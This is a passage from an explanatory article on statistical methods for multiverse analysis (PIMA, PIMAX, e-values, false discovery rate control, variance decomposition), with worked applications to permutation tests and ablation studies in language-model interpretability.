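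With 81 specifications there are about 2.4 × 10²⁴ subsets, too many to test. Using the maximum makes testing each one unnecessary, because removing specifications from a set cannot raise its cut-off. A score that exceeds the cut-off for the full set therefore also exceeds the cut-off for every subset that includes its specification.

Closed testing can also give a lower bound on how many specifications have an effect when it can't show which ones do. Suppose the tests reject {A, B, C} and all three pairs, but none of the specifications alone. The analyst can't identify any single specification as having an effect, but every pair includes at least one that does, so at least two of the three must have an effect. In general, the lower bound is the number of specifications minus the size of the largest subset that the procedure fails to reject.

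With maxT, the bound for the full set is the number of individually significant specifications. Tests that use the mean score can give a higher bound when many specifications each show a moderate effect. The bounds hold for all groups of specifications simultaneously, so an analyst can choose a group after seeing the results. *True Discovery Guarantee by Sum-Based Tests* (Vesely and Chen) documents an R package that can calculate these bounds for a multiverse.

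### How well does PIMA work?

Girardi and colleagues tested PIMA on simulated data with 100, 250 or 500 observations. They reused Simonsohn and colleagues' set-up of five noisy measures of one hidden variable, and added a confounder that every specification controlled for. They generated 5,000 datasets for each setting.

In one scenario, the outcomes were counts that varied twice as much as Poisson regression assumes. The standard test for a single specification had a false-positive rate of 15% to 17%, while the sign-flip test stayed close to 5%. For the five specifications together, the simulations compared PIMA with the bootstrap that Simonsohn and colleagues use for observational data. Both worked for linear regression, where the bootstrap combined with Stouffer's Z had more power. In the two scenarios with counts, the bootstrap usually had a false-positive rate above 5%, and for yes-or-no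 outcomes it rejected too rarely.

The bootstrap works poorly for yes-or-no outcomes because it subtracts the estimated effect on the log-odds scale. An outcome of 0 has log-odds of minus infinity, and subtracting a finite effect does not change it, so the modified data still contain the effect. The bootstrap also refits every specification on every resampled dataset, whereas PIMA fits each one once and only flips signs after that.

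The simulations didn't cover the adjusted p-values for individual specifications. For those, Girardi and colleagues rely on the closed-testing argument. The guarantee is also approximate in finite samples and becomes exact only as the number of observations grows.

### Vaccine hesitancy in Italy

Girardi and colleagues applied PIMA to a survey of 2,268 people in Italy about a future COVID-19 vaccine. They counted as hesitant the 1,359 people whose willingness was below 100 on a 100-point scale. They asked whether hesitancy changed between the periods before, during and after the spring 2020 lockdown.

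The specifications differed in how they modelled four control variables: age, perceived risk from COVID-19, general doubts about vaccines and an index of local deprivation. Each could enter as a straight line or as one of two flexible curves, giving 3⁴ = 81 specifications for each comparison.

| Comparison | Joint p-value, corrected for three comparisons | Specifications significant after correction |
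|---|---|---|
| During v. before lockdown | 0.14 | 0 of 81 |
| After v. during lockdown | 0.0008 | 29 of 81 |
| After v. before lockdown | 0.0006 | 81 of 81 |

In the second row, the joint test rejects clearly, but the individual results show that significance depends largely on how age is modeled. All 27 specifications that model age as a straight line are significant, compared with 2 of the 54 that use a curve. Girardi and colleagues suspect that a straight line fits the relationship between age and hesitancy badly, and that this creates a spurious difference between the periods.

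PIMA can't prevent this, because it corrects for the number of tests but is valid only if each specification handles its controls properly. In a simulation with 200 observations and no effect, replacing three confounders with indicators for being above or below the median raised the false-positive rate of a single sign-flip test from 5% to 21%, and PIMA's rate rose to 18%. Leaving out two confounders raised every specification's rate above 30%.

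The comparison of "after" with "before" is more convincing because all 81 specifications agree. If at least one of them handles the controls properly, the difference is real, even if nobody knows which one that is. This argument doesn't need a correction for multiple testing, because all 81 can be significant by mistake only if the sound one is a false positive, which has a probability of 5%. But every specification used the same strict definition of hesitancy, so their agreement doesn't show that the result would hold under a different one.

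### When observations come in clusters

PIMA flips the sign of each observation's contribution to the score separately, which assumes that observations are independent. Answers from the same person are not independent, and neither are sentences built from the same template. Suppose observations come in clusters of ten, and contributions within a cluster have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of their sum is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times what it would be under independence. Separate flips remove this correlation, so the flipped scores vary too little, and a nominal 5% test would have a false-positive rate of about 31%.

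Vesely and Andreella solve this in *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* by flipping whole clusters. PIMAX has four steps:

1. In each specification, fit a separate regression within every cluster and keep one number from it. If the variable of interest varies within clusters, this is its slope. If it is constant within each cluster, as a person's sex is across repeated interviews, it is the intercept.
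2. Treat these numbers as the data, and calculate each cluster's contribution to the score, adjusting for any controls that vary between clusters.
3. Flip the signs of the clusters at random, with the same flips for every specification.
4. Apply maxT or closed testing as in PIMA.

The usual alternative is a mixed-effects model, in which the analyst has to specify how the effects vary and correlate across clusters. Getting this wrong can cause false positives. PIMAX avoids this step, but it requires independent clusters, none of which dominates the result, and a reasonably accurate regression within each.

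The guarantee holds as the number of clusters grows, so adding observations to a few clusters is not enough. Five clusters have only 32 sign patterns, and reversing all the signs changes only the sign of the score. Without further control variables, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/32 = 0.0625, however much data each cluster contains.

Vesely and Andreella simulated 20 to 40 clusters and 100 specifications. Mixed-effects models with a Bonferroni-type correction produced too many false positives, especially with few clusters. PIMAX kept the false positive rate at or below 5%, within simulation error. Its joint test had more power with the mean score than with the maximum.

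They also analyzed disability among 5,325 older Italians, using 48 specifications and 408 tests. Chronic illness appeared to increase disability in some specifications and reduce it in others. One specification gave a protective effect with a p-value of 0.006, and a researcher who had run only that one might have reported it. Chronic illness was significant in a third of the specifications before correction and in none afterwards. After correction, age remained significant in all of them and sex in 71%. Correcting for 408 tests also makes real effects harder to detect, so chronic illness may still affect disability.

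### E-values

An *e-value* is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It resembles the payout from a one-euro bet against the null hypothesis. If the null is true, the bet doesn't make money on average, so a payout of 50 euros is evidence against the null. By Markov's inequality, the probability of an e-value of 20 or more under a true null is at most 1/20, so rejecting the null when the e-value is at least 20 gives a test at the 5% level.

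E-values are easy to combine because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values:

E[(e₁ + … + e_K)/K] = (E[e₁] + … + E[e_K])/K ≤ 1

This step doesn't use independence, so the average remains an e-value even if all K specifications share the same data. Averaging a thousand copies of an e-value of 3 gives 3, as it should, since the copies contain no extra evidence. P-values are harder to combine under unknown dependence. According to *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020), essentially no symmetric method of combining e-values under such dependence does better than the plain average.

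A researcher who has only p-values can convert them with a formula called a calibrator. Rognon-Vael and Rossell (2026), in *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis*, compare two:

mixture: e = (1 − p + p ln p) / [p (ln p)²]

inverse root: e = 1/√p − 1

| p-value | Mixture | Inverse root |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 0.001 | 20.8 | 30.6 |
| 0.000001 | 5,239 | 999 |

Converting p-values to e-values weakens the evidence considerably. A p-value of 0.05 gives an e-value far below 20. Reaching 20 requires a p-value of about 0.001 with the mixture and 0.002 with the inverse root.

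Rognon-Vael and Rossell also tried two methods that calculate e-values directly from the data. One compares likelihoods using a Bayesian prior, and the other uses permutations. In simulations with small samples, both calibrators gave stronger evidence of real effects than either direct method. In large samples, the inverse root calibrator did worse, while the permutation method nearly matched the mixture calibrator in some settings. But for logistic regression on 10,000 observations, the permutation method took more than three minutes, compared with a quarter of a second for the calibrators. Rognon-Vael and Rossell recommend the mixture, or permutations if the regression model may be wrong.

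### E-values or Benjamini–Yekutieli?

An average of e-values tests only the joint null. To find individual specifications, a procedure called *e-BH* sorts the K e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which

k × e_k / K ≥ 1/α

where e_k is the k-th largest. It then rejects the null hypotheses for the top k, which keeps the false discovery rate at or below α under any dependence. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure gives the same guarantee with p-values. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most

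αk / [K(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)]

The sum in brackets is about 5.2 for 100 tests and 8.0 for 1,728. The better-known Benjamini–Hochberg procedure leaves it out, but the proof of its guarantee requires independence or a particular kind of positive dependence. Goeman (2026) notes in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* that this condition is quite restrictive, although the procedure often seems to work when it isn't met.

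Allowing for any dependence among the p-values can greatly reduce the number of discoveries. On one set of 4,289 p-values, Benjamini–Hochberg makes 767 discoveries at the 5% level, and Benjamini–Yekutieli makes 129. Newer versions of both, which combine closed testing with e-values, never make fewer discoveries than the originals. On the same data, Goeman's version of Benjamini–Hochberg makes 801, and the version of Benjamini–Yekutieli that Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025) present in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* makes 145.

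Rognon-Vael and Rossell compared Benjamini–Yekutieli with a closed version of e-BH in simulated multiverses of 25 and 100 hypotheses. The two had similar power, though closed e-BH did slightly worse with 25 hypotheses and 1,000 observations and slightly better with 100 hypotheses and 10,000 observations. The advantage with 100 hypotheses must come from using the closed version. At the 5% level, plain e-BH never rejects a hypothesis with an e-value below 20, so with the mixture it never rejects one with a p-value above about 0.001. Benjamini–Yekutieli could reject hypotheses with p-values up to about 0.005 if it found all 48 real effects among the 100.

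They then returned to the British survey of teenagers that Semken and Rossell had analyzed, testing five kinds of technology use against eight measures of well-being. Of the 40 associations, 12 had p-values below 0.05 before correction. Benjamini–Yekutieli kept seven and closed e-BH kept four. The strongest association was between internet use and low self-esteem, with an odds ratio of 4.2 comparing the heaviest users with non-users. The fifth-largest e-value was 52.6, which would be significant on its own, but 5 × 52.6/40 is 6.6, well below the threshold of 20.

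Averaging over the eight outcomes gave e-values of 4,869 for internet use, 236 for social media and 13.6 for electronic games. Almost all of the internet use average comes from self-esteem, whose e-value of 37,790 contributes 4,724. A Bonferroni correction found significant evidence for all three, so averaging had less power here too.

The main advantage of e-values is that researchers can multiply them across independent datasets and decide whether to collect the next dataset after seeing the last. Multiplying doesn't work for specifications that share data, because the product of dependent e-values can have an expected value above 1. It also doesn't allow researchers to apply e-BH after each new dataset, because the false discovery rate across the repeated applications could exceed 5%.

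### Comparing the methods

| Method | Guarantee | Assumption about dependence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint test | An effect in at least one specification | Any between specifications; exchangeable units | Refits every specification for each resample |
| Bonferroni | Strong family-wise control | Any | Very low power for similar specifications |
| PIMA with maxT | Strong family-wise control | Any between specifications; independent units | One fit per specification; approximate in small samples |
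| Closed testing with mean scores | Lower bound on the number of effects in any group | Same as PIMA | May not identify which specifications |
| PIMAX | Same as PIMA | Any between specifications; independent clusters | Many clusters, each large enough for its own regression |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | False discovery rate | Independence or positive dependence | Guarantee may fail for other dependence |
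| Benjamini–Yekutieli | False discovery rate | Any | Stricter threshold as the grid grows |
| e-BH | False discovery rate | Any | Usually less power than Benjamini–Yekutieli |

Researchers who want to single out one specification after seeing the results should use PIMA, or PIMAX if the data are clustered. Both need the original data, because they work with each unit's contribution. Someone with only a table of p-values can use Benjamini–Yekutieli to get a list of likely effects, or Bonferroni to support a claim about a single one. E-values are most useful when more data may arrive later.

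## What should be shuffled in an interpretability experiment?

Simonsohn and colleagues could shuffle hurricane names because, if names don't matter, each storm would have killed the same number of people under another name. The equivalent hypothesis for an attention head is that it does nothing on any input, which can be tested without statistics. A network gives the same output every time it runs on the same input, apart from rounding, so if ablating the head changes the logit difference on even one sentence by more than rounding error, the hypothesis is false.

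A useful null hypothesis therefore needs some other source of chance. Researchers have mainly randomised four things:

| What they randomise | Null hypothesis | What a rejection shows |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of the effects on individual prompts | Effects are symmetric around zero across prompts | The head tends to push the output in one direction |
| Labels | The activations contain no information about the label | A simple model can read the label from the activations |
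| The model's weights | The method does as well on a network that hasn't learned the task | Training produced something that the method detects |
| The components in a circuit | The circuit is no better than most random ones | These components matter more than a random selection |

In a joint test, each random draw has to go through every specification, just as each shuffle of the hurricane names did.

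### Flipping signs: a worked example

Suppose a researcher ablates head 9.6 on many sentences and records how much the logit difference changes on each. If the head has no consistent role, a fall of 0.3 should be as likely as a rise of 0.3. She can repeatedly flip the signs of the effects at random and check how often their average is at least as far from zero as the real average. This is the simplest form of the sign-flip test behind PIMA.

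*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) used random sign flips to find the heads that help language models continue abstract patterns such as ABA, where the third word repeats the first. Wessel patched every head on up to 200 pairs of prompts, then randomly flipped the signs of the pairs' effects 5,000 times. As in the maxT method, Wessel compared each head's original average effect with the largest average from any head after each round of flips. In Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model with 208 heads, 29 heads passed when the prompts contained ten examples of the pattern.

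The same procedure works for one head and many specifications. Here are invented effects of head 9.6 on six prompts, measured as the fall in the logit difference:

| Prompt | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample ablation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
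| 6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 2.3 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 6.3 |

The average of the 18 effects is 6.3/18 = 0.35. Six prompts have 2⁶ = 64 sign patterns. Each pattern flips or keeps whole rows, so flipping prompt 3 reverses all three of its effects, and we only need to flip the totals in the last column.

The sum is largest, at 6.7, when all six totals are positive. Making a total negative lowers the sum by twice its size, so only prompt 3, whose total has size 0.2, can be negative without taking the sum below 6.3. Two sign patterns therefore reach 6.3, the real data and the real data with prompt 3 flipped. Reversing every sign in these two patterns gives −6.3 and −6.7, which also count in a two-sided test, so the joint p-value is 4/64 = 0.0625.

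The three specifications have p-values of 0.125, 0.125 and 0.031 when tested separately. Someone who had tried only resample ablation, which gave the 0.031, would have reported a significant effect. The joint test is just short of significance, though the smallest p-value it could have given with six prompts is 2/64 = 0.031.

If the specifications use different units, the researcher can first divide each column by its root mean square, which doesn't change when signs flip.

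Running the model takes most of the compute, and the test adds no runs. With 500 prompts and 1,000 specifications, there are half a million stored effects. Trying 10,000 random sign patterns takes about five billion additions, which a laptop can do in seconds. Anyone who has run a multiverse and saved the effect on every prompt can therefore get a joint p-value with little extra computation, but someone who saved only the averages would have to run everything again.

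### Shuffling labels

A *probe* is a simple model that predicts some property of the input, such as whether a film review is positive, from a network's activations. The usual test shuffles the labels, retrains the probe and compares its accuracy with the accuracy on the real labels. A rejection shows that the activations contain information about the label. It doesn't show that the network computed that information, which may already have been easy to read from the input.

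*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an extreme example. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond, because they hadn't corrected for multiple testing. The 2025 paper does something similar with BERT, an older language model, by giving it random weights. A probe on its activations still predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance, presumably because random layers pass on a lot of information about which words a review contains.

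Shuffling labels can also fail because the units aren't exchangeable. Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PhysSAE*, studied networks that learn to solve differential equations, and compared their activations with physical quantities at thousands of points in space and time. Neighbouring points have similar values, and shuffling a quantity across the points destroys this smoothness, so every quantity they tried matched the activations more than five standard deviations better than its shuffled version did. An untrained network would probably pass this test too, since it also computes smooth functions of space and time.

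### Networks that haven't learned the task

Patil and colleagues therefore repeated their whole analysis on other networks. For each equation, they used five untrained networks and either fifteen or eighteen that had learned different equations. In one case, a linear probe on the trained network explained 66% of the variance in the equation's diffusion term, while probes on 95% of the comparison networks explained less than 8%. This is much better evidence that the network learned something about its own equation.

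For language models, the results have been less flattering. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such tests, each with 100 randomised networks:

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Probes on every layer easily beat random guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the randomised networks.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers beat the randomised networks.
- **Locations of places in Pythia-160m, a small language model.** The randomised networks kept the trained model's word embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the first layer. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. After random layers this fell to about 38%, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

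That last figure is so large, despite the slight improvement, because the randomised networks hardly differed from one another. It is therefore a poor measure of how much the trained layers add.

The comparison also matters for *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of learned directions, in the hope that each direction corresponds to one concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the resulting directions scored about as well on automatic measures of interpretability as directions from trained models.

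Researchers can also randomise the tool instead of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some parts stay at random values. The trained ones reconstructed the activations significantly better in all 30 comparisons, but were significantly better at editing the model's behaviour in only 20. The paper ran each version only three times, so it may have missed real differences in some of the other ten.

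Twenty random networks are enough for a test at the 5% level, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21 ≈ 0.048. But running the whole grid of specifications on each one takes far more compute than flipping signs.

Comparing head 9.6 with the same head in a GPT-2 small with random weights isn't very useful. The random model doesn't reliably assign "Mary" a higher probability than "John", so there is no behaviour for the head to restore, and the patching formula divides by a number close to zero. Randomising a single block of layers, or using a partly trained version of the model, would be more informative. Each comparison tests something different, so the researcher has to say which one she used.

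### Random circuits

A researcher can test a circuit by comparing it with random circuits from the same model. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) built each random circuit by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until it had enough connections. Their null hypothesis is that the tested circuit has less than a 90% chance of being more faithful than a random one. With 100 random circuits, they can reject this at the 5% level if the tested circuit is more faithful than at least 96 of them.

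Beating random circuits of the same size is an easy test to pass. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and a random set of 26 contains all three name mover heads only about once in 190 draws. A circuit could therefore beat most random ones by including the most important heads, whatever else it contained. Shi and colleagues suggest making the test harder by using larger random circuits.

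The result also depends on where the random components come from. Wessel patched 16 significant heads and raised the model's accuracy on ABA patterns from 1% to 56%, while patching 16 random heads had no such effect. But the random heads came from those that had failed the significance test, so this was a weak comparison. Shi and colleagues found that removing a circuit for completing Python documentation did more damage than removing random circuits made from the rest of the model, but not more than removing random circuits made from the whole model.

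A circuit that beats the random circuits may still not be unique. Méloux and colleagues found many perfect circuits in tiny networks, and each of them would pass a test like this.

### Prompts from the same template

The worked example treated the six prompts as independent. Suppose instead that prompts 1 and 2 come from a template about shops, 3 and 4 from one about offices, and 5 and 6 from one about schools. If head 9.6 matters more for sentences about shops, its effect will be larger on both shop prompts, so they aren't two separate pieces of evidence about sentences in general.

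The researcher should then flip the signs of whole templates. The template totals are 2.6, 1.6 and 2.1, and there are only eight ways to assign signs to three totals. Only two of these, all positive (the real data) and all negative, give a sum as extreme as the observed one, so p = 2/8 = 0.25. This is the lowest two-sided p-value possible with three templates, and getting one below 0.05 requires at least six templates.

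Flipping single sentences is still reasonable if the claim is only about these three templates. The null hypothesis is then that the effects are symmetric around zero within each template. Wessel filled a fixed pattern with random words, so flipping single pairs was fine, but the results apply only to that pattern.

If templates have different numbers of sentences, the largest one may dominate the totals. Averaging within each template avoids this but gives a template with three sentences as much weight as one with three hundred. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* suggests that when several such summaries are defensible, the analyst can include them as another choice in the multiverse.

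### Skewed effects

An exact sign-flip test requires the effects to be symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis, not just to average zero. Suppose a head's effect is −0.1 on nine sentences out of ten and +0.9 on the tenth, so the average is zero. A sample of six sentences has a 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% chance of containing only −0.1 effects, which gives a p-value of 2/64 = 0.031. The test therefore has a false-positive rate of about 53% instead of the intended 5%.

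With 100 sentences the rate falls to about 7%, because the average of many effects has a nearly symmetric distribution even when the effects don't. A researcher with only a few dozen prompts or templates should look at a histogram of the effects before trusting the p-value.

The test is meaningless at any sample size when the metric can't be negative, as with the KL divergence between the outputs of the intact and ablated models or the absolute change in the logit difference. Any head with some influence has a positive effect on every prompt where it changes the output, so its effect will be significant with enough prompts. For these metrics, the researcher can compare head 9.6 with other heads instead.

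### Specifications with different prompts

Specifications don't always use the same prompts. Wessel, for example, kept only pairs that the model answered correctly, so the set of pairs depended on the model and the number of examples. Sign flips can handle this easily. The researcher draws one sign for each prompt in the whole pool. Each specification uses the signs of the prompts it includes, so two specifications that share half their prompts also share the signs for that half.

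Shuffling labels takes more care, because some labels may not be interchangeable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits are specialised for common or rare words. The task was to choose between "is" and "are", with nouns from three frequency bands. They ran circuit discovery once per band on each of three separate draws of prompts, and measured how much more accurate each circuit was on its own band than on the other two.

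Results from the same draw share circuits and test data, so Makou and colleagues shuffled the three band labels only within each draw. There are 6 ways to order three labels and 6³ = 216 ways to relabel all three draws, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/216, about 0.005.

One of the five models reached this minimum, and it was the only one still significant after correction for testing five models. With resample ablation, its circuits were 1.9 percentage points more accurate on their own band. With zero ablation, the advantage was only 0.2 points and not significant. One significant and one non-significant result are not enough to show that the two specifications disagree, and a direct test of the difference between them wasn't significant (p = 0.22).

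### Circuits chosen from the same data

Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any average effect, and their sampling errors were independent. A researcher measures them all on 500 sentences and calls the 26 with the highest averages a circuit. Selection alone will put those 26 about 1.5 standard errors above zero on average. If she then tests their mean on the same sentences, as though she had chosen the heads in advance, it will be about 7 of its own standard errors above zero.

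To correct for this, she has to repeat the selection inside every shuffle. For each sign pattern, she flips the effects of all 144 heads, picks the 26 highest again and calculates their mean. She can then compare the real circuit with circuits that had the same opportunity to benefit from chance. Wessel does this for a circuit of one head by using the largest effect. Patil and colleagues did something similar when they searched 512 directions in an autoencoder for the best match to a physical quantity. They trained a new autoencoder on each comparison network and repeated the search.

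This takes almost no computation when the selection uses only stored effects. But many circuit-discovery algorithms remove connections one at a time, and each removal changes the effects of the remaining connections, so the researcher has to rerun the algorithm for every shuffle. Méloux and colleagues reran fast approximate algorithms on 100 resampled datasets to measure the stability of circuits, so a test with 100 shuffles would be feasible for those algorithms.

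A simpler solution is to test the circuit on new prompts. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, selected heads using 20 prompts and ablated them on 20 others. The second set played no part in the selection, so there is no need to repeat the selection. New prompts are easy to produce, so this is the better option in most cases. If the claim is supposed to hold beyond the original templates, the new prompts should come from new templates.

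### When every effect is significant

Because prompts are easy to generate, it is also easy to detect effects too small to matter. Suppose head 9.6 lowers the logit difference by 0.01 on average, which changes the odds by about 1%, and the effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 across sentences. With 500 independent sentences, the expected average is less than half a standard error from zero. With 100,000, it is more than six standard errors from zero.

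The researcher can avoid this by choosing a *smallest effect of interest*, δ, before running the test. The null hypothesis is then that the effect is no larger than δ in any specification. To test it, she subtracts δ from every effect, flips the signs, and counts only large positive sums.

In the worked example, δ = 0.1 is about 3% of the average logit difference that Wang and colleagues measured. Subtracting δ from each of a prompt's three effects lowers the prompt's total by 0.3. The new totals are 1.8, 0.2, −0.5, 1.5, 0.3 and 1.2, which sum to 4.5. Five of the 64 patterns give a sum of at least 4.5, so p = 5/64 = 0.078. The one-sided p-value for δ = 0 is 2/64 = 0.031, so these data give some evidence that the head helps, but weaker evidence that it helps by more than 0.1.

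Claims that two things are the same also require a tolerance. Shi and colleagues count a circuit as equivalent to the full model if it has between a 40% and a 60% chance of scoring higher than the model on a random prompt. But they make equivalence the null hypothesis, so a circuit passes unless the data show otherwise. With five prompts, even a circuit that scored lower on all five would pass, because a circuit with a 40% chance of scoring higher on each prompt scores lower on all five about 8% of the time. They acknowledge that they did not study how often their test misses real differences. Making non-equivalence the null hypothesis would be safer, because a circuit would then need enough data to pass.

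One way to judge whether an effect is large enough to matter is to compare it with a case in which the answer is known. In a second task, copying a word from earlier in the prompt, Makou and colleagues found that circuits were 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate on their own frequency band, a statistically significant difference in all five models. Yet the connections found only for one band gave 81% to 97% as much benefit on other bands as on their own. The researchers then trained small models to use two different mechanisms, and checked by ablation that six of them did. In those six, the connections specific to one mechanism gave no benefit on the other. Compared with that, the differences between frequency bands are too small to suggest separate mechanisms.

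## Which analytic choices move the result?

When specifications in a large grid disagree, the analyst can find out which choices are responsible by dividing the variance of the estimates among the choices. The estimates must be on a common scale, but they don't have to share an estimand, because she isn't combining them into one number.

### A grid of six specifications

Suppose an analyst ablates head 9.6 in three ways and measures the damage with two metrics. To put the metrics on one scale, she records the percentage by which each ablation lowers the intact model's score. These are invented results:

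| Ablation | Logit difference | Probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 33 | 19 | 26 |
| Mean | 12 | 16 | 14 |
| Resample | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| Average | 21 | 19 | 20 |

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) splits each estimate into four parts:

estimate_jk = μ + a_j + b_k + (ab)_jk

Here μ is the overall average, 20. The *main effect* a_j is the average for ablation j minus μ, which gives +6, −6 and 0. The main effects b_k of the two metrics are +1 and −1. The *interaction* (ab)_jk is what remains after subtracting μ and both main effects. For zero ablation and the logit difference, 33 = 20 + 6 + 1 + 6, so the interaction is 6. Down the table, the interactions are +6, −3 and −3 for the logit difference and −6, +3 and +3 for the probability.

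Because the grid is complete, the variances of these parts add up:

- ablation: (6² + 6² + 0²)/3 = 24
- metric: (1² + 1²)/2 = 1
- interaction: (6² + 3² + 3² + 6² + 3² + 3²)/6 = 18

Their sum, 43, is the variance of the six estimates. With more choices, the model also includes an interaction term for every pair of choices, every triple, and so on. The interaction in this example also contains any random error, which the analyst can separate from it only by repeating each specification with new seeds.

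### First-order and total shares

The *first-order share* of a choice is the part of the variance that it explains by itself. Its *total share* also includes every interaction it takes part in. For choice i,

S_i = Var(E[estimate | option of i]) / Var(estimate)

T_i = E[Var(estimate | options of all other choices)] / Var(estimate)

These are the Sobol indices, which engineers use to find which inputs affect a simulation. According to *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014), Homma and Saltelli added the total index to Sobol's original index.

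Ablation has a first-order share of 24/43 = 56% and a total share of 42/43 = 98%. The metric has a first-order share of only 1/43 = 2%, but its total share is 19/43 = 44%. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) explains that a large gap between the two shares indicates strong interactions. Switching from the logit difference to the probability lowers the effect by 14 points under zero ablation and raises it by 4 points under each of the others. These changes nearly cancel, so comparing only the two metrics' averages, 21 and 19, would hide most of the metric's influence.

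The first-order share is also the average fraction of the variance that disappears when everyone agrees on one option. A particular option can differ a lot from this average. Agreeing on mean ablation would cut the variance from 43 to 4, but agreeing on zero ablation would raise it to 49.

Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, found a real example in the hurricane data, the choice of whether to take the logarithm of storm damage. This choice changes the average estimate by only 0.06 deaths, but their figures imply a typical (root-mean-square) change of about two deaths in individual specifications, more than the median estimate of 1.63. Main effects explain only about half the variance of the hurricane estimates.

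They also analyzed the surveys that Orben and Przybylski used to study teenagers. In the two American surveys, the most influential choice was which kind of technology use to measure, and about 80% of its influence was a main effect. In the British survey the figure was 21%, so the effect of switching from one technology to another depended heavily on the other choices, such as the measure of well-being.

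### Calculating the shares or fitting a model

If the grid is complete, the analyst can calculate the shares directly, as in the example. Many researchers instead regress the estimates on the options and compare the coefficients, usually without interactions. This works when interactions are small, as in a flood-risk model that *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) uses as an example. For the hurricanes, leaving out the interactions would make the logarithm of damage look irrelevant.

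*Functional ANOVA* is the general name for splitting a function into main effects and interactions. In machine learning, it often means fitting a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to the results and decomposing the forest's predictions. The forest can represent interactions, but the shares of variance computed from it are only as accurate as its predictions.

Rewolinski and colleagues show the problem with three yes-or-no choices. Changing either of the first two always moves the result by 5 percentage points, up or down depending on the other. Changing the third always moves it by 4 points in the same direction. The first two should therefore have larger total shares than the third, but regression gives them no influence, and the random forest gives them total shares of 0.36 each, compared with 0.63 for the third. Each tree is trained on only a random sample of the eight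 specifications and uses averages for the missing ones, which weakens the estimated interaction between the first two choices.

A fitted model is more useful when the grid is too large to run in full, though the analyst should then check its predictions on specifications not used to fit it. She should also ignore the p-values from ANOVA software, because they are computed as if the leftover variation were independent random error, which it isn't when specifications share data.

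### Fixed and random options

The calculation above treats the options as *fixed*. It describes three particular ablation methods and two particular metrics, and assumes nothing about where they came from. An analyst who wants to know how much ablation methods matter in general has to treat the options as *random*, meaning as draws from a population:

a_j ~ N(0, σ_a²)

She would then estimate σ_a² and the corresponding variances for the metric and the remainder. The standard method is *restricted maximum likelihood* (REML), which removes the overall average and finds the variances that make the remaining differences most probable.

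For the six invented results, REML estimates a variance of 17 for ablation, 0 for the metric and 38 for everything else. Ablation's share is 17/55 = 31%, much lower than the 56% in the description of the grid. Each ablation average uses only two estimates, so the three averages would differ somewhat even if ablation had no main effect in the population. REML subtracts the variation expected from this alone.

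The 31% is also an *intraclass correlation*, the correlation the model implies between two specifications with the same ablation method and different metrics. Three ablation methods and two metrics are too few to estimate any of these numbers well.

Estimating a variance component for a population of options requires the options to be exchangeable, and zero, mean and resample ablation aren't. A *mixed model* can treat the ablation methods as fixed and the sentence templates as random. Mahale applied REML to circuit sizes, but the options weren't a random sample, so the resulting percentages are best read as describing the grid of options tested.

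### Splitting up the interactions

Total shares can add up to more than 100%, because an interaction counts towards every choice involved. *Shapley attribution*, a method from game theory, avoids this. The analyst adds the choices one at a time, records how much more variance each one explains, and averages over all possible orders. If ablation is added first, it explains 24 and the metric adds 19. If the metric is added first, it explains 1 and ablation adds 42. Ablation therefore gets (24 + 42)/2 = 33 and the metric gets (1 + 19)/2 = 10. In a complete grid, this divides each interaction equally among the choices involved.

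Here are the results of all four methods for the same six numbers:

| Method | Ablation | Metric | What happens to the interaction | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order share | 56% | 2% | Separate, 42% | Complete grid |
| Total share | 98% | 44% | Counted in full for both | Complete grid |
| Shapley attribution | 77% | 23% | Split equally | Equal division is fair |
| REML | 31% | 0% | In the remainder, 69% | Options are exchangeable draws |

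Shapley attribution gives each analytic choice a single number, which is convenient for ranking. First-order and total shares together also show whether a choice acts alone or through interactions with other choices, which the Shapley number doesn't.

### Different options, different shares

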